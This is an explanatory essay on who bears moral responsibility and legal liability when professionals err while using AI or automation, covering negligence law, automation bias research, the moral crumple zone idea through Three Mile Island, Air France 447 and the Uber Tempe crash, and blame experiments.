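# Who is blamed when professionals err with AI: the moral crumple zone, legal liability and defensive decisions

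## Responsibility, accountability and liability when a professional uses AI

Doctors, judges and lawyers increasingly work with AI systems that suggest a diagnosis, estimate a risk or draft a document. The professional usually makes the final decision and takes much of the blame if it turns out badly, even when other people chose, built and configured the system. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who takes the blame for a failure of an automated system over which they had limited control. Familiar examples come from the accidents at Three Mile Island, on Air France flight 447 and with Uber's self-driving test car. Whether the blame is fair depends on what the professional was responsible for, and in which sense of "responsible".

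Suppose a woman goes for a routine mammogram. The hospital's AI system marks a faint patch as suspicious. The radiologist looks at the patch, judges it to be normal tissue and sends her home with a clear result. Fourteen months later, a surgeon finds a tumour that has spread from the place the AI had marked.

The radiologist overruled the machine when it was right, but others also shaped his reading. The developer, the company that builds or sells the system, chose the images the software learned from. It also set the threshold at which the software marks a patch, which affected how many healthy women's scans it would mark. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system into use. It chose this product over others, decided whether to train the staff, and set how many scans a radiologist should read in a morning. A regulator allowed the product onto the market for a stated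 purpose.

### Cause, blame and having to explain

Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, follow the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in separating several senses of "responsible". Causal responsibility is the broadest. Under the test they adopt, something is a cause if it is a necessary element in a set of conditions that together were enough to bring about the outcome, even if it is not the main cause. The radiologist's dismissal of the mark clearly meets this test, since a recall would have led to the tumour being found sooner. The developer's threshold may also meet it. If the software constantly marks healthy tissue, radiologists learn to dismiss the marks, and the threshold is then part of why he dismissed this one. The hospital's schedule could also be a cause.

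Identifying who caused a harm does not settle who deserves blame, though people often hear it that way. NHS England has advised investigators of patient safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because of its association with blame. Porter and colleagues think this worry can go too far. Causing a harm is necessary for moral responsibility and for liability, but it is never sufficient for either.

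Moral responsibility also requires control and knowledge. The radiologist must have been practically able to act otherwise and able to foresee what might follow. In the scene, he seems to meet both conditions. This is less clear if the hospital never told him that the software does unusually well on faint patches, or if his list left him only a few seconds per image. Control and knowledge are matters of degree, so he may bear only part of the fault. Blame also requires that he fell short of some duty or standard of care for others. A careful radiologist who misreads a truly ambiguous patch has made a mistake but may not deserve blame for it.

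The software can cause the harm, but it can't be held responsible for it. No legal system treats it as a person, and Porter and colleagues add that it can't be a moral agent because it can't choose to act differently. In their view, talk of handing responsibility to the AI is therefore meaningless, except as a way for the people around it to shed their own.

Accountability means having to explain and justify a decision to someone who can impose consequences. (Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" more narrowly, for deserving blame.) The radiologist will have to explain his decision to the hospital's incident review and perhaps to the medical regulator, which can restrict his licence, even if everyone ends up agreeing that he did nothing wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, contrasts an unassisted judgment, which belongs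 to an identifiable licensed clinician, with an algorithm's output, for which accountability spreads across developers, deployers and users. Accountability spread this widely is easily lost, but the clinician is still easy to identify. Sánchez cites a September 2026 opinion article according to which the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, has already received referrals about doctors' misuse of AI systems.

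Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm. It can fall on someone who did nothing blameworthy, as when an employer pays for an employee's mistake. A *liability sink* is a person who is held legally liable for a system's errors even though others contributed to them. As with the moral crumple zone, this is usually the person closest to the harm.

### What the patient would have to prove

In common-law countries such as England and the United States, the patient usually seeks compensation through a negligence claim. The claim has four elements: the defendant owed her a duty of care, the defendant breached it, she suffered damage, and the breach caused that damage.

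A radiologist who reads a patient's scan clearly owes that patient a duty of care. Whether the software's developer also owes one is less settled. In 2026 Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce on how existing law applies to AI. Hardly any cases have reached the courts, so the statement is informed opinion and not precedent. *You could be liable for not using AI*, by the barrister Mandagere (2026), summarises the statement as meaning that a developer may owe a duty over scan-reading software if it knew, or should have known, that the output was likely to contain errors that radiologists would find hard to detect and that would cause harm.

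Most of the argument is over breach, which means that the defendant fell below the standard of care, the conduct the law expects of a reasonably competent professional in the same field and circumstances. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) sets out the two cases that English courts apply together. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper. Under *Bolitho* (1997), that opinion must also have a logical basis, so following a practice that the whole profession accepts is not always a defence. American courts have traditionally relied on custom, meaning what competent physicians in the specialty actually do. In 2024 the American Law Institute (ALI), a private body whose summaries of the law many courts consult, shifted its version of the standard from custom towards reasonable care.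 According to ALI's *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025), juries applying this version could sometimes override an outdated customary practice, though many courts will continue to rely heavily on prevailing practice for now.

So the court would treat the mark only as evidence, and ask whether competent radiologists looking at that marked patch might reasonably have dismissed it. Berz argues that rejecting the advice of a system with a better average record than doctors is not negligent in itself. Under Berz's proposal, which no court has yet adopted, clinicians would have a duty to follow the system, if at all, only where its use is lawful and suits the patient, a body such as England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence has endorsed it, and the clinician can understand in clinical terms why it produced this output. However, the law firm Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction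 Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) cites an example from the legal statement in which a radiologist faces criticism for not using an effective cancer-detecting system at all.

The patient must also prove causation, meaning that, more likely than not, reasonable care would have spared her the harm. If the tumour had already spread by the day of the mammogram, she may lose however careless the reading was. When AI is involved, it may also be hard to reconstruct what the system would have produced if someone had used it properly. Written records therefore matter a good deal. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, tells hospitals in its *guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues* to document the reasons for following or overriding an AI recommendation. Mandagere explains that missing evidence can hurt the defendant, because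 a court may read the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically if the defendant's own breach of duty has left her short of evidence.

Damage is the harm itself. If a colleague had caught the tumour a week later and the delay had not affected the patient's treatment, she would have nothing to claim for.

Two other doctrines extend liability to more defendants. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for its employees' negligence at work even if the employer did nothing wrong, so a patient harmed by a salaried radiologist's negligence can usually sue the hospital. This is harder in the United States, where many hospital physicians are independent contractors. Vicarious liability doesn't cover the software's own errors, because it makes one person liable for another person's wrong. Under the second doctrine, an English hospital owes its patients a duty that it cannot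 delegate, so it cannot defend itself by blaming a defect in the developer's product. It would have to pay the patient and then try to recover the money from the developer under a contract or statute.

Product liability makes the manufacturer of a defective product liable for the harm it causes, even if the manufacturer took every care. The defect may lie in the design, in the manufacture of a particular item, or in missing instructions and warnings. These rules are hard to apply to software. Most American courts that have considered the question for healthcare software have been reluctant to apply product liability, reasoning that the program only advises and a physician decides. In Britain, the law firm Clyde & Co thinks that radiology equipment with built-in AI might count as a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, but that a chatbot consulted by a clinician may well not. The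 Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, intends to look at the Act's definition of a product.

A gap in liability appears if the software leaves the tumour unmarked and the radiologist, reasonably relying on a well-tested system, agrees with it. If the court accepts his defence that he met the standard of care, the claim against him fails, and the patient has to pursue the developer under rules that may not cover its software. Claimants therefore have good reason to avoid suing developers. NHS Resolution consider claims far more likely against the treating organisation than against developers, and the American case *Sampson v. HeartWise* helps to explain why. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, as saying that in most US states, too, the provider remains the liable party when a clinician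 uses an AI tool.

### Two kinds of error

A system that sorts scans into suspicious and clear can make two kinds of error. A *false positive* is a mark on healthy tissue, and a *false negative* is a tumour left unmarked. Lowering the threshold for marking a scan as suspicious leads to fewer false negatives but more false positives.

How often each error occurs depends heavily on how rare the disease is. In Berz's example, a mammogram detects 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 9% of healthy women, and 1% of all the women have the disease. For 1,000 women, those rates give roughly the following results.

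| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 9 | 89 | 98 |
| Not marked | 1 | 901 | 902 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only 9 of the 98 marks are real. Doctors often guess that a positive result from such a test means a 90% chance of cancer, but the true figure is about 9%. A radiologist who disagrees with a mark will therefore be right about nine times in ten, which makes the radiologist in the opening scene look less reckless. It does not clear him, because his job is to find the nine real ones. Systems in use can perform much worse. Sánchez reports an independent test of a commercial model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which hundreds of American hospitals had adopted. Across 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of the cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians could not see this because they met the alerts one patient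 at a time.

### Why the person watching misses the machine's mistakes

People learn to ignore a system that raises false alarms and to trust one that performs well. That trust can lead to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Sánchez reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but twelve of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The AI was fake and its error rate was far higher than that of real products, so these percentages should not be applied to clinical practice. The direction of the effect is harder to dismiss,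 and experience reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

Professionals can also be misled when an AI fails to flag a problem. In another study in the same review, ten British breast-screening readers assessed 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. The sample was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors. In a further experiment, physicians did about as badly when the same wrong advice was attributed to a human expert instead of an AI, so the weakness is not specific to AI.

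People can also notice an AI's error and still fail to correct it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides human oversight into monitoring, which means detecting and interpreting signs that something is wrong, and intervention, which means having the opportunity and the means to stop or change the result. In a simulation with trainee radiologists, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that when trainees had put a case in the correct risk category, they still changed the patient's management to match a wrong AI estimate 19.4% of the time.

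Research on monitoring has a long history, mostly in cockpits and control rooms. Bainbridge observed in 1983 that automation leaves the operator two jobs, to monitor and to take over, and *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision* starts from this observation. Humans are poor at monitoring. *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* explains that people who watch for rare targets respond more slowly and miss more than people who watch for frequent ones, and that they get worse over time. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and they disagree about whether the task exhausts attention or bores people until their minds wander. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a study in which detection fell by 15% within half an hour of monotonous work.

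Reliability makes this worse. Operators of systems that fail once in ten million hours of use tend to underestimate the chance of failure and trust the system too much, according to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*. The bottom row of marks and misses in the table shows a medical example. Someone checking the scans that the software has passed is looking for one cancer in about 900 images, and will agree with the software hundreds of times before they should disagree. Reading a scan is more active work than watching a dial, so the laboratory figures may not transfer exactly.

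A recent failure seems to make people more alert, though perhaps not for long. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) tested people overseeing AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, by planting defects with no visible sign of trouble. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects right after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between, though these numbers are small. Participants who missed a defect were often highly confident in the result, so they had no reason to check it again.

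Porter and colleagues propose that a role should include only duties that the person can carry out, given their abilities and the support they have. Expecting a driver to take over instantly from an automated car fails that test, and telling a radiologist to catch every rare miss probably does too. Even so, as Clyde & Co read the legal statement, a professional in England who does not exercise appropriate oversight of an AI system's output risks a finding of negligence. In principle the standard of care should protect a radiologist who misses a tumour, because he is judged against what a reasonably competent radiologist would have caught, and if most would have missed it there is no breach. But in practice the experts who advise the court will be studying a single scan, usually knowing that it contains a tumour.

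## Three Mile Island, Air France 447 and the Uber crash: where the moral crumple zone idea comes from

Long before hospitals used AI to read scans, investigators judged reactor operators and pilots who had failed to catch an automated system's failure, and they too knew the outcome. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses two such accidents to introduce the idea of the moral crumple zone, then applies it to self-driving cars.

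The name comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash, absorbing the force of the impact to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, a human operator takes the blame for a failure and so protects the technology, because the rest of the system still looks sound once everyone treats the operator as the faulty part. Elish allows that this can happen by accident as well as on purpose.

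The argument is that automation moves much of the control from the operator to the engineers who decide what the machine will do and the managers who decide how people will work with it, while responsibility tends to stay with the operator. American aviation rules, for example, have for decades made the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, even though the autopilot now flies most of the route. *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (2015), an earlier study by Elish and Tim Hwang, found the same pattern in the history of twentieth-century lawsuits over autopilots. Pilot error had long been the catch-all explanation for crashes.

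Elish writes about how the American public and press assign blame, not legal liability, so her argument does not directly concern liability sinks. But she expects public perceptions to influence the law through news coverage and official accident reports.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. The plant had two separate water circuits. Water in the first flowed through the core, absorbed its heat and passed it to water in the second, which turned to steam and drove a turbine. If the water stopped circulating, the core would overheat.

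At about four in the morning, two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow in the second circuit. Within seconds, the automation shut down the reactor and started backup pumps, as designed. But someone had left valves closed after a routine test two days earlier, so the backup water could not get through. A relief valve had also opened to release pressure in the core, but it jammed open, and cooling water drained away.

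The operators faced a mass of alarms and had no instrument that directly showed the level of the cooling water. They had to infer it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They believed the system had too much water, so they shut off pumps that the automation had started. The core went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and by Elish's account over a third of the uranium melted.

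Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Elish notes that the coverage drew on press releases from the plant's managers, the governor's office and the nuclear regulator. An Associated Press story on the regulator's report began by reporting that operators had turned a minor accident into a major one. It mentioned only at the end that the plant's design made it hard to control.

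The presidential commission that investigated the accident found systemic problems, and one of its main recommendations was to design control rooms around the people who use them. It also wrote that the equipment was good enough that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been minor. Those failures could also include the managers', who had known about the clogging for weeks but kept the reactor running, and had directed workers to test the valves in a way that cut corners to save money. But the popular story still focused on the operators. As late as 1999, a journalist said in a documentary that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left it alone.

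### Air France 447

In 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Brazil to France crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. On the A330, the pilots' controls send signals to computers, which move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. In the usual mode, called Normal Law, the computers override any command that would make the plane stall. A plane stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and the remedy is to lower the nose. If the computers lose a reading they need, they switch to Alternate Law, which gives the pilots more direct control but removes the protection against stalling.

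Over the ocean, ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, the computers switched to Alternate Law, and one of the two junior pilots pulled back on the stick, which raised the nose. A stall warning sounded. The plane was still above 30,000 feet more than a minute later, so the pilots had enough height and time to recover, but they kept the nose up. The wings should have met the air at about 3 degrees, and a stall begins at about 10, but the angle reached 23 degrees and later 41.

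At 41 degrees the computer treated the reading as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The pilots could not feel each other's movements through their control sticks, and at one point, without either knowing it, one pushed forward while the other pulled back. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

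France's accident investigators concluded in 2012 that the frozen sensors had started the sequence of events and that the crew's responses had led to the crash. They also listed the aircraft's feedback to the crew and the crew's training among the causes. Elish found that American news outlets focused on the pilots, often quoting the investigators' phrase about a loss of "cognitive control". CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus already knew about icing in these sensors and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this aircraft.

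The junior pilots had also spent most of their careers in Airbuses that largely fly themselves, so they had little practice at flying by hand. Elish adds that under American certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over. If the takeover then goes badly, the rules have no category for a failure in the handover itself, so the failure can only be attributed to the pilot.

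### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel as the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Elish wrote before the official inquiry had finished, and much more evidence is now available.

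The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, conducted the inquiry. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds before impact from the car's data and cameras.

| Seconds before impact | The software | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
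| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds off braking for one second | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding off | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
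| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never detected that she was crossing the road. Its engineers had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers to expect them. The engineers had added the one-second delay to stop the car from braking hard at false alarms. If hard braking could no longer prevent the crash after that second, the software would not brake hard to reduce the impact.

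The Volvo had its own automatic braking, but Uber switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path. The car's own braking would have avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but when a British research group restaged the crash on a test track, the standard car also either missed the dummy or slowed down a lot.

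Vasquez had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, including 23 glances in the last three minutes. Her streaming account was playing a television show throughout. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. It therefore named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's loose oversight of testing.

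Uber had also made the safety driver's job harder. Until the autumn of 2017, two people rode in each car, one watching the road and the other taking notes on a laptop. Uber then gave both tasks to one person and provided a tablet to make note-taking easier. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people per car. Uber's cars had cameras facing the driver, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of Vasquez before the crash.

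According to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), managers were pressing staff to "crush miles" at the time. Five days before the crash, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division emailed executives and lawyers, urging them to put the second person back in each car. Some staff believed Uber had removed that person to save on labour, which Uber denied.

Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that Vasquez, the driver, could face charges. The local county attorney's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to another county. That county's attorney, Sheila Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and sent the case back. She also recommended an expert analysis of what the driver would or should have seen that night, because the crash video probably did not show it accurately.

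Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, as *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* recounts. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The conviction is a felony but could become a misdemeanour if she completes probation. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), the prosecutor told the hearing that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer replied that with only one person in the car, a crash was bound to happen eventually.

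The two sides also disagreed about what she had been looking at. Her lawyers said it was a messaging program for Uber staff on her work phone, and that the show was playing on her own phone on the passenger seat. She had earlier told the NTSB she was using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data contradicted this. Because of her plea, no trial settled the question. The answer would affect how much she is to blame, since a driver reading her employer's messages is distracted partly by her job.

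Uber soon settled with Herzberg's family. Arizona's governor suspended the company's testing, and in May 2018 Uber closed its Tempe operation and laid off Vasquez. It resumed testing that December on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. Each car again had two people in it, the Volvo's own braking system stayed on, and a new camera system alerted drivers who looked away for several seconds.

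### Four questions about control

These accidents suggest a test for anyone who takes the blame when an automated system fails. It has four questions about the person's control:

- **Information:** could they tell what was going wrong?
- **Time:** could they work out what to do, and do it, before the harm occurred?
- **Skill:** did they have the training and recent practice to respond well?
- **Authority:** did they have the power to take the step that would have prevented the harm?

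The last step is to compare the answers with the blame the person received. The person is in a moral crumple zone if the blame clearly exceeds their control, and the case is stronger if others had more control but took less of the blame.

Devitt (2022), in a chapter on soldiers who work with AI, also ties blame to knowledge and control, but adds that ignorance does not excuse people who kept themselves uninformed.

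The operators at Three Mile Island mainly lacked information. They had the authority to run the pumps but ran them wrongly because their instrument readings were misleading. They had no authority over the earlier decision to keep running a plant with a recurring fault. The pilots of Air France 447 had full authority and, at first, enough time. But their information was confusing, and they lacked skill largely because their jobs had given them little chance to practise.

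Vasquez is the hardest of the three to excuse. She could have braked at any moment, Uber had trained her, and she had driven the route 73 times. Nothing blocked her view of Herzberg. She lacked information because she was looking at something else, so Devitt's exception seems to apply to her. In her favour, people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, and she had to do it alone.

The radiologist in the mammogram example had the skill and the authority to act on the mark, but perhaps not enough time or information.

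### Scapegoats, responsibility gaps and many hands

Elish says that a moral crumple zone is more than a scapegoat. People usually choose a scapegoat to draw blame away from themselves, and the scapegoat may have had nothing to do with the harm. A moral crumple zone can form without anyone choosing whom to blame. For example, the certification rules for autopilots would leave the pilot as the only faulty part even if everyone at Airbus and the regulator had acted in good faith. The person in the crumple zone has also usually contributed something to the harm, which is why the blame persists.

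Philosophers use the term *responsibility gap* for cases where nobody, including the operator, can fittingly be blamed for a harm. This might happen if a system learns behaviour that its developers could not have foreseen and its users could not have controlled. The three accidents don't look like this. Managers at Three Mile Island knew about the clogging, Airbus knew about the sensors, and Uber had decided to switch off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking. There were others to hold responsible besides the operators, even if it is hard to say how much blame each deserved.

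That difficulty is known as *the problem of many hands*. When dozens of people contribute to a system, it is hard to find anyone who contributed enough to answer for the result. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described it in 1996 as one of four barriers to accountability in computing. It explains why the people who built the system escape blame, and Elish's idea describes who gets blamed instead.

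However, a moral crumple zone does not always form when many hands contribute to an accident. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. When a technician typed certain commands too quickly, the machine delivered a dose while its screen showed that it had not. Nissenbaum uses the case as an example of many hands, but the technicians escaped blame. The *New York Times* wrote of a "Computer Mistake", and patients and families sued the manufacturer.

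Elish gives two reasons for the difference. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also had no way of knowing that anything was wrong, except from patients' complaints of pain. The second reason suggests that a moral crumple zone requires some control, because it is hard to blame someone who could not have prevented the harm. Operators are most exposed to blame when they had one chance to prevent the harm and missed it, even if other people had many.

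### The objection that the operators made mistakes

All these operators did make serious mistakes, which is an obvious objection to the moral crumple zone idea. The reactor operators turned off pumps that the core needed, the pilot pulled back when he should have pushed forward, and Vasquez wasn't watching the road. Elish does not deny this. She writes that the operators' actions "without a doubt" contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island, and that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable when machines cannot be.

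Calling the blame misplaced therefore requires some way of measuring how much control the operators had, and Elish does not provide one. Without it, the idea is too easy to apply. Investigators can always look further back and find a designer or manager who could have acted differently, and each time they do, the operator's share of the control appears to shrink. Elish's evidence about blame is also thin, since it consists largely of a few headlines and news stories. (Experiments have since tested more directly whether people blame the human or the machine.)

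Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, draw on safety science to argue that accidents often have no single root cause and can happen even when every component works as intended. They advise investigators to assume that operators acted in good faith and used their best judgment given the information they had. This is good advice for preventing accidents, but it doesn't settle who deserves blame for one that has happened, because the most effective fix may have little to do with the person most at fault.

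A better reply is that investigators can measure control without first deciding whom to blame. They can put a different person with the same training and instruments in the operator's seat and ask how often that person would have prevented the harm. They can then ask the same about the designers' and managers' decisions. If most competent replacements would also have failed, the operator had little control, whatever mistakes they made. If a different decision by the company would nearly always have prevented the harm, the company had a lot of control.

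The Tempe crash shows that such measurements are possible but can easily go wrong. The police had an officer drive the same car towards a colleague with a bicycle. The officer could see her from 637 feet away, but was driving at 5 mph and looking for a pedestrian. The website Visual Expert criticises the police for ignoring research which shows that people supervising a self-driving car perform much worse than people driving an ordinary one. It also accuses the NTSB of contradicting itself by describing this weakness at length and then naming the driver's inattention as the probable cause.

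Inattention can be a typical result of the job and still be the cause of the crash, and the NTSB says that it does not assign blame. But the criticism matters to anyone who does. The right comparison for Vasquez is another safety driver who is alone in the car and some way into a repetitive route, whereas the NTSB's figure of two to four seconds is for a driver who was already paying attention.

In the eleven months before the crash, Uber caught 18 of its safety drivers breaking its ban on phones, even though it seldom checked. Wired describes a 2013 trial in which Google employees, told to watch the road while their cars drove themselves, typed on their phones, curled their eyelashes and fell asleep. Google ended the trial within weeks and decided that its cars must not rely on a human driver. Another driver in Vasquez's place might well have been looking away too. But fewer would have spent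 a third of the trip looking down with a television show playing, and she deserves some blame for that if the NTSB's account of the phone is right.

The same method shows that Uber had at least as much control as Vasquez. Leaving the Volvo's automatic emergency braking on would probably have saved Herzberg, and a second person in the car might have. Uber had months to consider both measures, while Vasquez had a few seconds to react. Prosecutors charged her and not the company, which fits Elish's pattern. But Three Mile Island is the stronger example of a moral crumple zone, because Uber also faced consequences and Vasquez was more at fault than the reactor operators. Uber paid Herzberg's family and lost its Arizona programme, and the operators were trying to do their jobs with instruments that misled them.

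## Experiments on whether people blame the human or the machine

Press coverage can show that people blamed a pilot or driver, but not whether they would have blamed a machine for the same mistake. To find out, researchers write a short invented story, called a vignette, and change one detail at a time, such as whether a person or a computer was steering.

The best-known experiments of this kind involve cars that a human and a computer control together. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) reported three, and the published version (Awad and Levine, 2020) added two. In every shared car, a main driver steers while a supervisor watches and can override the driver. Sometimes the software supervises a man called Hank, and sometimes Hank supervises the software.

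The story has two versions. In one, the brakes fail on a mountain road with a pedestrian ahead and an empty lane alongside. The main driver stays in the lane, the supervisor doesn't override, and the pedestrian dies, so both make a mistake. In the other, the pedestrian is in the next lane. The main driver correctly stays on course, but the supervisor overrides and swerves into the pedestrian, so only the supervisor makes a mistake.

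Participants rated from 0 to 100 how blameworthy each driver was and how far each had caused the death. The two questions produced similar answers, so the researchers combined them. The first study had 786 American participants, recruited online, and included cars with two human drivers or two computer programs for comparison. These were the average ratings:

| Main driver | Supervisor | Only the supervisor errs: main driver / supervisor | Both err: main driver / supervisor |
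|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 21 / 84 | 74 / 74 |
| Human | Machine | 19 / 84 | 78 / 53 |
| Machine | Human | 16 / 87 | 57 / 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 22 / 81 | 68 / 69 |

When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver, and it hardly mattered whether the driver was a human or a machine. When both made mistakes, people blamed the human much more than the machine. The human's blame rating was about the same as when both drivers were human, but the machine's fell from about 68 to the fifties when it shared the controls with a human.

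The second study, with 779 participants, found the same thing when it compared cars in which a human and software share control with cars that have a single driver. After the same fatal failure to swerve, software scored 76 when it drove alone, 60 with a human supervisor and 49 with a human main driver. Participants rated either the car or its manufacturer. The two sets of ratings were similar, and the researchers report them as one figure, so a human's presence seems to lower the manufacturer's rating as much as the car's.

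Awad and Levine worry that juries will therefore put too little pressure on manufacturers to make shared-control cars safer. They point out that American carmakers largely escaped liability for occupants' injuries until the 1960s, because people blamed crashes on bad driving.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. In the first two studies, people rated the human about 17 points above the machine when both erred. When the researchers rewrote the story as a realistic news article, the gap was 11 points among 375 online participants and 2.6 points among 2,000 people chosen to represent the American population, who rated both drivers in the high 60s. The 2.6-point gap is very small but statistically reliable. In another study, the driver had to choose between killing one pedestrian and killing five. The preprint reported no reliable gap in that study. The published version reports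 a gap of 3.6 points, but it leaves out the participants who had rated the car's programmer and uses a simpler statistical model.

### More blame or too much blame

These results don't show that people blame humans too much. The software isn't a moral agent, so someone could reasonably blame Hank more than the car for the same mistake (though this wouldn't explain the low ratings for the company). Hank also has plenty of control, since he has a working override and the story presents his failure to use it as a decision. A better test of the moral crumple zone would use an operator who could hardly have prevented the crash.

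Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, ran a similar test with 250 participants. In their scenario, a driver named Robyn is supervising a car that has driven itself without trouble for a long time. When the car can't handle a situation, it prompts Robyn to take over immediately. Robyn fails to, and the car crashes. Depending on the version, Robyn was paying attention, looking for a podcast, reading the news, or thinking about dinner or a holiday.

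Participants understood that distraction made Robyn, the driver, less aware of the road and less able to take over, but this understanding had no detectable effect on how responsible they held Robyn. They rated a distracted Robyn about 10 points more responsible than an attentive one, and the ratings did not differ significantly between a Robyn who had picked up a distraction and one who had simply drifted off. In every version, they held Robyn far more responsible than the car or its manufacturer, and responsibility did not shift to the manufacturer as Robyn's ability fell.

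Beckers and colleagues think this is unreasonable, because responsibility should not exceed a person's ability to control the outcome. That seems too strong as a general rule, because a driver who reads the news has chosen to become less able to respond. Many participants argued similarly that Robyn had agreed to supervise the car and then hadn't. But this argument is much weaker when the driver's mind wanders, since nobody decides to daydream and monotonous supervision makes it likely. The mind-wandering version of the experiment is the best experimental evidence that people blame operators too much.

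The participants may not have known how hard the job is. The researchers did not tell them about the research on vigilance, and 201 of the 250 had rarely or never driven a partially automated car. The few who mentioned human limits, such as slow reactions, held Robyn less responsible.

### Overrides that are hard to use

People notice whether an operator has any controls at all. Beckers and colleagues cite earlier studies in which participants shifted responsibility to the car or its manufacturer when the person inside had no way to override it. But people seem to neglect whether an override would have helped.

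In *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024) found that people blame a human more for an AI's mistake if the human could in theory have taken control, even when the human lacked the time or ability to do so.

In one experiment described in *The Illusion of Control* (Dinerstein, 2024), 136 Norwegians read about a self-driving car that swerved into traffic and badly hurt two people. Half of them learned that the car had a manual mode, which its owner had chosen not to use, and they condemned the owner more than the other half did. The researchers found the same effect with a surgical robot that cut an artery, an AI that missed a tumour on an X-ray, and a program that lost a widow's savings. In a later experiment with 454 Americans, a manual mode made people more likely to think that the owner had caused the accident and could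 have prevented it. People still blamed the owner when the AI was a safer driver than a human.

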